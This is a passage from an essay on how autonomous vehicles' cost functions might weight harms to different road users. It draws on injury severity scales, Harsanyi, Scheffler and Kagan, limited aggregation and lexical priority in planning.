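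The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports weighted sums in general and gives no reason to prefer equal weights. Harsanyi could write his result as an unweighted sum only by choosing a suitable scale for each person, which is the same rescaling trick.

Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem are numbers that fit a ranking of gambles and may not measure welfare. The economist John Weymark later formalised this objection. Ana would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of death to avoid a broken leg. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, the broken leg might reduce her welfare by 4 per cent as much as death would, and she could still refuse a 3 per cent chance of dying. A sum that uses her score of 2 would then not measure total welfare.

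Harsanyi dismissed this objection. He replied that policymakers who choose by adding up these utilities are utilitarians, and that refusing to call the numbers welfare only disguises the fact. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) took the objection more seriously and added assumptions to the theorem to support a utilitarian reading. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agreed that a defence of Harsanyi by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he found the defence inadequate on normative grounds.

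Greaves thinks much of the dispute is about words. A cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary English doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another without having any fixed idea of how much better, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to make the term precise.

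This is a good defence of measuring Ana's losses by her gambles. It is less useful for a car, which has to compare her losses with Ben's. Even if the scores of 2 and 5 measure each person's own welfare perfectly, the theorem gives no way to convert one into the other.

Harsanyi also asked what an observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of the group. The observer could put harms to different people on one scale by judging whether it would be worse to be Ana with a broken leg or Ben with one. But the scale would then depend on the observer's judgement, and two careful observers could disagree.

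### Comparing injuries instead

Crash researchers mostly avoid the problem by comparing injuries instead of welfare. They use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the six-point scale behind the Munich planner's harm estimates. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the scale as anatomically based, so it grades damage to the body rather than its effect on the person's life. A person's MAIS grade is the grade of their worst injury.

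The grades are only a ranking, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. To add injuries together, researchers need amounts, and many get them from health-adjusted life years. The most common version, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), weights each year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). An injury that lowers someone's health from 1 to 0.8 for ten years takes away 2 QALYs. Someone who dies with 40 healthy years left loses 40, as much as 20 of those injuries would take away. The method compares harms to different people by treating a year of full health as worth the same to everyone.

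The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) turns QALYs into fractions of a death. For each kind of injury, the department takes an estimate of the share of remaining healthy life that the victim loses, then averages these shares within each MAIS grade. The same fractions appear in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which the agency uses to assess rules for trucks and buses.

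The Department of Transportation multiplies each fraction by the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

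| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Injuries equal to one death | Value of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (MAIS 1) | 0.003 | 333 | $43,000 |
| Moderate (MAIS 2) | 0.047 | 21 | $667,000 |
| Serious (MAIS 3) | 0.105 | 9.5 | $1.5 million |
| Severe (MAIS 4) | 0.266 | 3.8 | $3.8 million |
| Critical (MAIS 5) | 0.593 | 1.7 | $8.4 million |
| Unsurvivable (MAIS 6) | 1 | 1 | $14.2 million |

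On this scale, about 333 minor injuries equal one death. The weight for a minor injury, 0.003, is rounded, so the unrounded weight could imply anything from about 286 to 400. The gap between the lowest two grades matters more, because a moderate injury counts for nearly 16 minor ones, and a car that confused the two could easily choose a different trajectory.

The dollar amounts don't solve Robbins's problem, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Richer people tend to pay more for the same reduction in risk, so a scale based on each person's own payments would protect them more. The department avoids this by using the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

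The department also warns that a constant value of life suits small risks, such as one in 10,000, and isn't appropriate for much larger ones. A constant value therefore fits ordinary driving better than an emergency in which someone faces a 30 per cent chance of injury. The department tells analysts to report the values for injuries and deaths separately as well as in total, because they come partly from different methods. An official can look at both figures before deciding, but a car's cost function has to combine them into one number.

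### What an average injury leaves out

Each of these scales misses some of the ways the same injury affects people differently. The Abbreviated Injury Scale gives a broken wrist the same grade in a violinist and a retired teacher. QALYs count the pain and lost movement and how long they last, but usually at average values, so they don't reflect the damage to the violinist's career. FMCSA adds costs such as medical care and lost productivity to the fractions in the table, but it uses averages for those too.

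The choice of scale changes how deaths at different ages compare. Suppose a 25-year-old who dies loses 55 healthy years and a 75-year-old loses 11. The younger person's death is five times as bad when measured in QALYs, but the two deaths are equally bad when each counts as one statistical life. This is so even though the fractions of a statistical life assigned to injuries were originally calculated in QALYs.

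In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The agency returned to a single value in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its proposal.

Frailty is different because it affects the injury itself. The same impact is likely to break more bones in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old, and the older person may take longer to recover. A planner that estimates injuries for an average body will underestimate the harm to older pedestrians, even if it is meant to measure only physical damage. Giving the car more information about each person could correct this, but it can also go wrong, as Goodall's helmet case shows.

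### Aiming for the better-protected rider

In Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, suppose a collision would have a 40 per cent chance of killing the helmeted rider and a 70 per cent chance of killing the other. A car that gives both riders equal weight hits the helmeted one. Gerdes and Thornton extend the problem to cars. Software that could recognise makes and models would steer towards the vehicle with the best crash protection, whose owner would lose some of the safety they had paid for.

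They also object that the policy would discourage people from wearing helmets. This argument seems weak for emergencies. A rider will almost never be one of two people a car has to choose between, so a helmet would still be well worth wearing. But the same cost function runs in ordinary traffic, where it could give riders with helmets a little less room every time the car passed them. Riders might notice that, and it would affect far more people than the emergencies would.

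Whatever riders do in response, it seems unfair that the one who took a precaution gets hit. Raising that rider's party weight wouldn't reliably fix this. In the example the weight would have to exceed 1.75, but in a slower crash with death rates of 10 and 30 per cent it would have to exceed 3.

A designer could instead leave helmets out of the harm estimate and have the car choose at random between riders who are otherwise alike. In the example, the average chance of a death would rise from 40 to 55 per cent. Some people would accept that increase for the sake of fairness, and others would think it too large.

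However, a planner that ignored protection altogether would wrongly treat hitting a cyclist like hitting a truck. A vehicle's body protects its occupants much as a helmet protects a rider, so designers who count the truck's protection but not the helmet's need a reason other than accuracy. One possible reason is that a heavy vehicle protects its occupants partly by making collisions worse for everyone else, whereas a helmet puts nobody at risk.

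### A scale for public use

A defender of injury scales can reply that they weren't meant to measure private welfare. A car deciding among strangers needs a standard that treats people alike and that it can apply with the information it has. On this view, the scales are right to leave out the violinist's career, because her plans don't entitle her to more protection from strangers. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a similar point in 1975 about a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However much he wants the monument, his claim on others for help with it isn't as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

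A public scale also answers the rescaling argument. Once a serious injury counts as 0.105 for anyone who suffers it, "pedestrians count double" means specifically that the car treats one serious injury to a pedestrian as equal to two serious injuries to passengers. An inspector could check whether a car's choices fit that rule.

Even with a fixed unit, the choice of severity scale can affect whom a car puts at risk. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a 10 per cent chance of death, and another gives a passenger a 30 per cent chance of a serious injury at MAIS 3. The Munich planner's scale assigns both outcomes a severity of 1, so their expected harms are 0.10 and 0.30, and the car puts the cyclist at risk. On the Department of Transportation's scale, the expected harms are 0.10 and about 0.03, and the car puts the passenger at risk. Everyone has a party weight of 1 in both cases. An argument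 for equal weights is therefore incomplete without a severity scale.

A public scale can't ignore welfare completely, either. Nobody would accept one that ranked a bruise above paralysis, even though it would be easy to use and would treat everyone alike, because paralysis is worse for almost everyone. The defence is most convincing for differences peculiar to one person, like the violinist's career, and less convincing for differences that affect a large group in the same direction. If impacts regularly hurt older pedestrians more than the scale predicts, every car that uses it will give them too little protection.

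Adjusting the scale for frailty would correct that, but it would also shift some of the risk to sturdier people, just as accounting for helmets steers the car towards the rider wearing one. Many people would accept the adjustment for frailty and reject the one for helmets. They might say that nobody chooses to be frail, whereas the unprotected rider could have worn a helmet. That may be a good reason, but it depends on how each person became vulnerable, and a severity scale measures only how badly they would be hurt.

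## Which moral priorities can fixed weights express?

Once regulators have chosen a severity scale, a party weight has a definite meaning, and a designer can use it to state whose harm should count for more. Fixed weights can express some moral priorities exactly and others only roughly, but they can't express at least one familiar moral distinction.

### Equal, partial and protective weights

If every weight is 1, a unit of expected harm counts the same whoever suffers it. An inspector can test for this in a simulation by swapping the passenger's and the pedestrian's risks in every manoeuvre. The total for each manoeuvre stays the same, so the car's choice should too.

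A weight of 2 on the passenger expresses a constant degree of partiality, because risk to the passenger counts twice as much as the same risk to a person with a weight of 1, whether that risk is large or one in a million. Fixed weights can also give extra protection to people outside the car, such as cyclists. If cyclists have a weight of 2 and the passenger has a weight of 1, a car passing between a cyclist and a truck keeps moving towards the truck as long as each step adds less than twice as much risk for the passenger as it removes for the cyclist.

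Regulators can set limits in similar terms. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, a system facing an unavoidable risk to human life may not weight people by their personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it, which a passenger weight of 2 would seem to do. A higher weight for pedestrians looks compatible with the rules, under which manufacturers should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

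Fixed weights also make a car's choices consistent. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) lists consistency as one of three aims for manufacturers and regulators, along with avoiding public outrage and not putting off buyers. Even a rule that sounds sensible can easily make choices inconsistent. An example is the rule that a car should choose whatever is safest for its passenger unless this raises the total risk noticeably (by at least 0.03).

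| Option | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Under this rule, the car prefers A to B and B to C, because the totals differ by only 0.02 each time. But it prefers C to A, so its choice among the three may depend on the order in which it compares them. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle, because it gives each option a single number. This also lets an auditor look for pairs of recorded choices that no single set of weights would produce.

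Bonnefon and colleagues' survey results are compatible with a fixed weight. In one survey, an average of 23 per cent of participants thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian. In another, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Weighting the passenger's death at anywhere between 1 and 10 times a pedestrian's would match the majority in both cases. These results aren't good evidence that people want cars to favour passengers, though, because one death against one death is a tie under equal weights, and people who reject the sacrifice may see no reason to make it.

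### One person at a time

In a weighted sum, the importance of one person's harm doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else. The sums that Harsanyi's theorem supports all have this independence. This is why the pedestrian's 2 per cent risk in the three-manoeuvre example, which was the same in both swerves, didn't affect the choice between them. A 50 per cent risk in both wouldn't have affected it either.

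Fixed weights are convenient for engineers because they let a car ignore everyone whose risk it can't change. They are also controversial, because many people care how one person's risk compares with another's.

The equality term in the Munich planner breaks the assumption. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the planner swerves towards the third party if the pedestrian's risk is 2 per cent either way, but towards the barrier if that risk is zero either way. Raising the pedestrian's risk from zero to 2 per cent narrows the gap between the most and least endangered people from 20 percentage points to 18 in the swerve towards the third party. The gap stays at 20 in the swerve towards the barrier, because the third party is completely safe there. Someone who cares about equality can defend this result, but someone who thinks only the size of each person's risk matters will find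 it odd that the pedestrian's risk affects the choice when it is the same in both swerves.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. It is compatible with the independence assumption, because the importance of Ben's loss depends on how badly off he is and not on how he compares with Ana. But his weight has to change with his own situation. One way to write the view is to add up a curve that gets flatter as people's lives go better:

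Value = √L₁ + √L₂ + … + √Lₙ

L is how well a person's life goes overall, and a higher value is better. Many curves other than the square root would also work.

Suppose Ben's life is at 25 on this scale and Ana's is at 100. Losing one unit lowers the total about twice as much if Ben loses it than if Ana does, so a weight of 2 for Ben would be nearly right for minor injuries. The ratio rises to 2.4 for a loss of 16 units and 3.1 for a loss of 24, so the same weight would give Ben too little protection from serious injuries.

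A car is unlikely to have data on how well anyone's life is going, and the Commission's ban on weighting personal characteristics would probably prevent it from using such data. A designer might try giving a higher weight to a class of road users who tend to be worse off. How well this works depends on how strongly belonging to that class correlates with being worse off.

Suppose that 70 per cent of pedestrians and 20 per cent of passengers are badly off, and that harm to badly off people should count double. The average weight would be 1.7 for pedestrians and 1.2 for passengers, so the designer might count harm to a pedestrian about 1.4 times as much as harm to a passenger. If passengers and pedestrians meet at random, this weight is too low in the 56 per cent of encounters where only the pedestrian is badly off, and too high in the 38 per cent where the two are equally well off. In the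 remaining 6 per cent, only the passenger is badly off, so the car favours the pedestrian when it should favour the passenger.

A prioritarian would have to justify giving pedestrians more weight on the grounds that they tend to have worse lives, which may be true in some cities but not others. Pedestrians' being easier to injure can't be the reason, because the severity scale already counts that.

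### "Save the one in the car"

In an interview published in October 2016, *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, as saying that if a car knows it can save at least one person, it should "save the one in the car". *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016, in *Fortune*) reported this as a policy of saving the people in the car even if pedestrians had to die.

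Daimler, the parent company, denied it. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company said that the press had misquoted it and that it had not decided to favour occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another.

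It is hard to tell how much context von Hugo's interviewers left out. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* carried nearly the same words, so it is unlikely that one reporter made them up. But both outlets attributed the words to an interview at the Paris Motor Show, and both could have left out the same context.

Even as quoted, the remark might not have been about weights. Von Hugo spoke of cases where the only certainty is that the car can prevent one death. If a car with equal weights were certain to save its passenger by going one way and had a 60 per cent chance of saving a pedestrian by going the other, it would save the passenger. With five pedestrians and the same chance of saving each, going the other way would save three people on average, so the car would sacrifice the passenger. A car would need a higher passenger weight, or an absolute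 rule, only if it still protected its passenger in the second case.

Daimler's statement is also hard to turn into a cost function. Read strictly, a ban on weighing lives rules out equal weights as well as unequal ones. The company said it concentrated on avoiding dilemmas and on giving everyone the highest possible safety, but these aims don't determine what a car should do when making one person safer puts another at greater risk.

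### A multiplier for one's own interests

Suppose a manufacturer did want to defend a higher weight for passengers. It could start from a proposal in moral philosophy that has nothing to do with cars. As Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, describes it, consequentialism demands that people give their own projects and relationships only as much attention as these deserve from an impersonal point of view. He thinks this asks too much. He suggests letting each person count their own interests M times as much as anyone else's, where M is some number greater than 1. A person may do what they prefer instead of what would be best overall, as long as:

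loss to others ≤ M × what the person would lose by doing what is best

The switches at 1.11 and 8 in the three-manoeuvre example also apply to M. If M is 3, a passenger deciding for themselves may swerve towards the third party instead of into the barrier, but may not brake.

A passenger weight of 3 in a cost function sets the same threshold as Scheffler's multiplier, but it requires the priority that Scheffler only permits. Under Scheffler's multiplier, people are always free to do what is best overall, even at great sacrifice to themselves. A passenger in a car with a fixed weight of 3 doesn't have that option. The dial that Contissa and colleagues proposed would come closer to Scheffler's view if the passenger could choose any weight from 1 to 3.

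Scheffler also asks whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others stand to lose. A finite multiplier can't express such a limit. Raising M from 3 to 1,000 only raises the number of others a person would have to die to save from four to 1,001.

His argument may also not apply to a manufacturer. He wants to leave people room to pursue their own lives, but an engineer who gives passengers extra weight is favouring customers, and the engineer's own life is not at stake. A defender could reply that the car acts on the passenger's behalf. In that case, it matters what the passenger is permitted to do, including whether they may hurt someone to stay safe.

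### Kagan's objection

Kagan pointed out in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) that the multiplier applies to the size of others' losses, regardless of who causes them. His example is a person who could kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Most people think nobody has to give up $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But a multiplier M large enough to permit keeping the money would also permit the murder, because both choices weigh $10,000 against a death.

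The same thing happens when only lives are at stake. Suppose M is 3 and Ana can save two strangers only by dying. Her death counts as 3 and their deaths count as 2 in total, so she may decline. Now suppose she can save herself only by killing two strangers. The numbers are the same, so she may kill them under the multiplier too.

A car with a passenger weight of 3 behaves similarly. If its brakes fail with two people ahead, and hitting a barrier would kill the passenger, the weighted harm is 3 for hitting the barrier and 2 for carrying on, so the car carries on into the two people. If a runaway truck is about to crush the car, and the only escape is across a pavement with two bystanders on it, the weighted harm is 3 for staying put and 2 for swerving, so the car swerves into the bystanders.

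Many people would find the swerve harder to justify. They might say that the second car kills two people, whereas the first only fails to save them. But the first car is probably doing harm too when its brakes fail and it runs over two people. Woollard points out in *The New Trolley Problem* that a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian counts as doing harm even if the driver merely fails to swerve, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

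In a cleaner case, the runaway truck is heading for the two bystanders. The car could stop it by driving into its path, which would kill the passenger. If the car stays out of the way, it allows two deaths but doesn't cause them. The totals are still 3 if the passenger dies and 2 if the bystanders die. Lowering the passenger's weight below 2 would stop the car from swerving into bystanders, but it would also make the car block the truck. No fixed weight for the passenger would keep the car from both swerving into bystanders and sacrificing the passenger to save them.

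Woollard supports the distinction with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto a trapped man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Both men's lives are at stake in each case, yet it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on.

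She argues that our bodies and belongings are not really our own if other people may damage them whenever they like, or if we have to use them to help others who need them more. We therefore need both protection against being harmed and permission, within limits, not to help.

Woollard discusses the view of Brian Talbot and colleagues that machines aren't agents, so the only moral question about their behaviour is how good or bad the results are. On a view like this, a driverless car can't violate anyone's rights, any more than lightning can. But Talbot and colleagues don't conclude that engineers should build machines that simply maximise good results, because a person who designs a machine to kill someone still seems to wrong the victim. Woollard thinks there may be no settled answer yet to when a driverless car's behaviour counts as someone's doing harm, and that society may need to agree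 on one. She rejects the easy option of deciding that the rule against doing harm doesn't apply to these cars.

### Scheffler's reply

In a 1992 essay, Scheffler replied that Kagan's comparison obscures some differences in how much people must sacrifice. Refraining from murder usually requires less sacrifice than saving a life. It takes almost no sacrifice to refrain from sending poisoned food to distant strangers, but a great deal to keep them all from starving. The $10,000 inheritance would also come with guilt, fear and a risk of prison, so giving it up is a smaller loss than giving up $10,000 of one's own savings.

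This may be a good answer about the uncle, but it doesn't help with the cars. The software has no conscience, and the passenger loses exactly as much whether the car stays in front of the truck that threatens it or blocks the truck that threatens the bystanders.

Scheffler's more useful point here is that a world where people regularly killed for personal advantage would be far worse than one where they regularly declined to make large sacrifices for strangers. He acknowledges the difficulty that his multiplier applies to single acts, and no single murder brings about such a world. But one decision about a cost function governs every car that runs it. If people knew that a whole fleet would drive onto the pavement to protect its passengers, they might reasonably stop feeling safe there. A designer could add a penalty for that loss of safety, but it would apply to a type of manoeuvre and be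 separate from the weight on anyone's injuries.

He then considers restricting the multiplier. Under his "no-harm" version, people may give their own interests extra weight, but they may harm others only when doing so leads to the best overall result. Ana may still decline to die for two strangers, but she may no longer kill two strangers to save herself. She could also kill one person to save five, which many defenders of ordinary morality would forbid.

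Scheffler suggests that rules against harming are easier to teach and follow than duties to prevent harm, and that they fit our natural sense of what we are responsible for. He claims only that someone can consistently accept the multiplier without accepting the murder in Kagan's example, not that he has proved the restriction right.

Under the restricted multiplier, a car would give its passenger a weight of 3 when deciding whether to block the truck and 1 when deciding whether to swerve into the bystanders. The weight would then depend on which trajectory the car is considering and what causes the danger, so it would no longer be fixed. A designer could keep the weight at 3 and add a constraint against harmful swerves, but then the constraint, rather than the weight, would express the moral priority. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) similarly argue that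 rules that minimise harm can't account for the difference between a right not to be harmed and a right to be helped.

The restriction would also rarely allow a car to favour its passengers. The planners described earlier mostly weigh collisions that involve the car itself. If hitting someone counts as doing harm even when the car only fails to swerve, nearly every injury they consider outside the car is one the car would inflict. The passenger's extra weight would then apply only in unusual cases, like the truck heading for the bystanders. Someone who wants passengers to count for more in ordinary traffic would need to argue that imposing a small risk on a cyclist isn't the same as harming one.

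## Can weights stop many small harms from outweighing a life?

No finite party weight can stop enough minor injuries from outweighing a death, just as no finite multiplier could limit how much morality demands of someone. On the US Department of Transportation's scale, about 333 minor injuries equal one death when every party weight is 1. If the person who might die has a weight of 1,000 instead, it takes about 333,000 minor injuries.

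A single manoeuvre is unlikely to involve a choice between one death and hundreds of bruises, but a fleet can make the same trade over many journeys. Suppose an emergency stop has a 1 per cent chance of giving the passenger a minor injury, such as a strained neck. If a minor injury counts as 0.003 deaths, the expected harm is 0.00003 deaths, so a car that weights passengers and pedestrians equally brakes only if this lowers a pedestrian's risk of death by more than 3 in 100,000. If the fleet meets 100,000 cases just below that threshold and never brakes, about three more pedestrians die and about 1,000 passengers avoid a minor injury.

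### Claims too small to count

T. M. Scanlon argued against this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a man called Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and waiting for the match to end would leave him in pain for about an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer can complain only about missing 15 minutes of football, a much weaker complaint than Jones's. The viewers are separate people, so nobody suffers their combined loss.

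Comparing complaints strictly one at a time can't explain why we should save a hundred people from death rather than one, as most people think we should, because each of the hundred has a complaint exactly as strong as the one person's. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a compromise in which we add up claims only if they are strong enough, compared with the claims they compete with, to be relevant. Under views of this kind, which philosophers call limited aggregation, a large number of people facing a life confined to bed can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can.

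In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar explains Voorhoeve's test for relevance. Suppose Yolanda could either avoid a headache or save Xavier's life. She would have a duty to put up with the headache, so her headache doesn't count against his life, and neither does anyone else's. She wouldn't have a duty to give up her legs for him, so losing one's legs does count, and if enough people would lose theirs, their losses could together outweigh his death.

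To follow this rule, a car would have to give a minor injury a weight of 0 when someone's life was at stake and a weight of 1 when only minor injuries were at stake. The weight would then depend on what other people faced, which isn't possible in a sum with fixed weights.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen applies Voorhoeve's idea to driving. A driver must choose between a risk of permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and an equal risk of causing a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars without hurting anyone. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide. Under his principle, "Minimize Relevant Harms", the driver should minimise the sum of expected harms, other things being equal, after leaving out those too slight to compete with the most serious claims.

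A sum in dollars would probably give the opposite result and protect the cars. If each parked car were worth $20,000, the thousand cars would be worth $20 million, whereas the Department of Transportation values preventing a serious injury at about $1.5 million. A planner that ignores property avoids this result, but the problem returns if the rocks would give a thousand people minor injuries. On the department's scale, those injuries count as much as three deaths.

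### When combining cases changes the answer

Limited aggregation can produce inconsistent rankings. Lazar describes a series of harms: death, lost legs, lost fingers and headaches. Each harm is relevant to its neighbour but not to the one two steps away. Suppose enough people would lose their legs to outweigh one death, and enough others would lose fingers to outweigh the lost legs. The lost fingers can't outweigh the death, because they aren't relevant to it. Saving the legs is then better than saving the life, saving the fingers is better than saving the legs, and saving the life is better than saving the fingers.

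In 2018 the philosopher Joe Horton raised a different problem, which he called a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation. Hart restates it with invented figures in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In this version, four lost limbs are exactly as bad as one death, and four lost fingers are exactly as bad as one case of paraplegia. Lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

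| First group | Second group | Group to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | First |
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

The last row combines the two rows above it. The second group wins both of those, so it seems it should win the combined case too. But the last row is also the top row with 100 cases of paraplegia added to the first group and only five lost limbs added to the second. The first group was already winning the top row, and it has gained more people than the second group, with worse injuries, so it seems it should still win.

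Hart would save the first group even after those additions, because he thinks switching to the second would be devastating for a theory. He accepts that this reverses the results of the two separate choices and argues that every version of limited aggregation must sometimes do this. He compares it to a football team that has the better player in every position but loses to a team that plays well together. Similarly, someone's impending death changes whether a lost finger matters to the decision.

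This is a reasonable reply for a hospital that knows everyone who needs help. It is harder to apply to traffic, where the grouping can depend on arbitrary engineering choices. If two cars decide separately, one faces the choice in the second row and the other faces the choice in the third, and both help the second group. If one computer controls both cars, it faces the choice in the fourth row and helps the first group. A weighted sum gives the same answer whether the cars decide separately or together.

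Risk makes the grouping matter even more. Lazar says it would be absurd to treat a very low probability of killing someone on the way to the shops as seriously as killing them for certain. A person may take that risk just to buy popcorn and chocolate, so claims must get weaker as the harm gets less likely. But if enough people make enough such trips, somebody will eventually die for the sake of popcorn, which is the kind of trade limited aggregation was meant to forbid.

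The emergency stops have the same structure. In any one of them, a pedestrian's 3-in-100,000 risk of death might be close enough to the passenger's 1 per cent risk of a strained neck for both to count, and the car could then permissibly not brake. Over 100,000 such decisions, not braking would on average kill three pedestrians and spare 1,000 passengers a strained neck. The same theory would forbid that trade if it were a single choice with certain results. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that views of this kind have unacceptable implications in cases that involve risk and several decisions.

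Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the conflict isn't specific to risk, because similar cases arise when every outcome is certain. He thinks Horton's argument relies on doubtful principles about how choices made at different times should fit together. This objection may be enough to defend a person who faces one decision after another. But the engineers who program a fleet settle all 100,000 stops at once, so they can't easily say that each stop was a separate choice.

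Lazar is more optimistic about extending limited aggregation to risky choices and proposes several ways of doing it.

### An ordering that no weight can match

A stricter approach is to rank the considerations. Under lexical priority, a car compares trajectories by the risk of death and uses comfort or travel time only to break exact ties. A dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

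In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no formula can express this kind of ordering as a single number if both quantities vary continuously. Suppose a formula could. At each level of risk, the most comfortable trajectory and the least comfortable one would get different totals, with a gap between them. The gap for any higher level of risk would lie entirely above that one, so no two gaps could overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so such a formula is impossible.

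A large weight can still reproduce the ordering if risk changes only in steps. Suppose the car minimises

C(a) = w × R(a) + K(a)

Here R(a) is the risk of death on trajectory a, and K(a) is the cost of discomfort and delay, which is always between 0 and L. If two different risks always differ by at least d, the safer trajectory saves at least w × d and costs at most L more in comfort and delay. The safer trajectory then always has the lower total, provided that

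w > L ÷ d

For example, let K run from 0 to 5, and suppose the software rounds every risk to the nearest 1 in 100,000. The weight has to be above 500,000, so one million works. If the software rounds to the nearest one in a billion instead, the weight has to be above five billion. As the rounding steps get smaller, the required weight grows without limit, and if probability is continuous, no weight is large enough.

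With a weight of one million and no rounding, the car accepts up to 5 in a million of extra risk to avoid the worst discomfort and delay. If it made that trade ten million times, as many as 50 people would die. Rounding doesn't prevent such deaths either, because risks of 1 and 4 in a million both round to zero on the coarser scale. The car therefore treats them as equal and picks whichever trajectory is more comfortable.

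### Dropping one axiom

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what a machine's preferences must look like if it gives safety this kind of priority. They start from the axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity, which requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, for Ana, the passenger described earlier, a 2 per cent chance of death is as bad as a broken leg.

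Shakerinava and colleagues replace the continuity axiom for one catastrophic outcome with an axiom they call "Safety First". Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the catastrophe is worse than every gamble with none. They prove that representing these preferences then requires two numbers for each gamble, compared in order. The first depends on the probability of avoiding the catastrophe. The second is the expected utility if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and it matters only when the first numbers are equal.

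They then extend the result to Markov decision processes, which model a series of decisions where what happens next depends only on the current situation and the chosen action. They assume that past events don't change how the machine ranks possible futures. Under a further technical assumption, there is always a policy that picks one definite action in each situation and is best wherever the machine starts.

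Policies that maximise a reward while keeping average risk below a limit lack this property. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-a-million chance of death per trip, the fast route carries a 2-in-a-million chance and the slow route carries none. The quickest policy within the limit is to flip a coin before each trip and take the fast route on heads. This is odd, because the fast route is acceptable only if the car sometimes takes the slow one.

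Shakerinava and colleagues also compare three ways of planning a path around an unsafe area. A planner that puts a finite penalty on risk takes a short cut through part of the area. A planner with a limit on risk may do the same, unless the limit is zero. The lexical planner takes the longer way around it. The researchers acknowledge that lexical planning makes sense only when the two objectives can't be traded against each other, which may be uncommon in practice, and that lexical problems remain hard to solve. They also note that a simpler reward with a single number may be enough when a machine's environment is known and doesn't change.

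### Constraints and conflicts between them

Gerdes and Thornton object on practical grounds to expressing a priority with a huge weight. When one term in the total is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable, and the car may make extreme or rapidly changing movements. If risk dominates the total, the car might swerve in response to a tiny difference in risk that is only sensor noise. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so with a large enough weight on risk, the comfort term can be lost to rounding.

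They also think that a huge weight hides what the designer means. An engineer could make hitting a pedestrian a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel, but the intention is that the car should avoid the pedestrian however sharply it has to turn. Gerdes and Thornton would write this as a constraint against hitting anyone, so that the car compares only the remaining trajectories for smoothness. (A designer could use a constraint in the same way to protect people who have nothing to do with the danger.)

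Absolute constraints become a problem when every possible trajectory breaks at least one. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the software treats both edges of the lane as absolute limits, so the car gets stuck and blocks the traffic behind it. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the software obeys whenever it can. When it can't, it applies a very high penalty for breaking the constraint instead. With soft lane edges, the car can pass on the left where overtaking is allowed and no one is coming, or use the shoulder.

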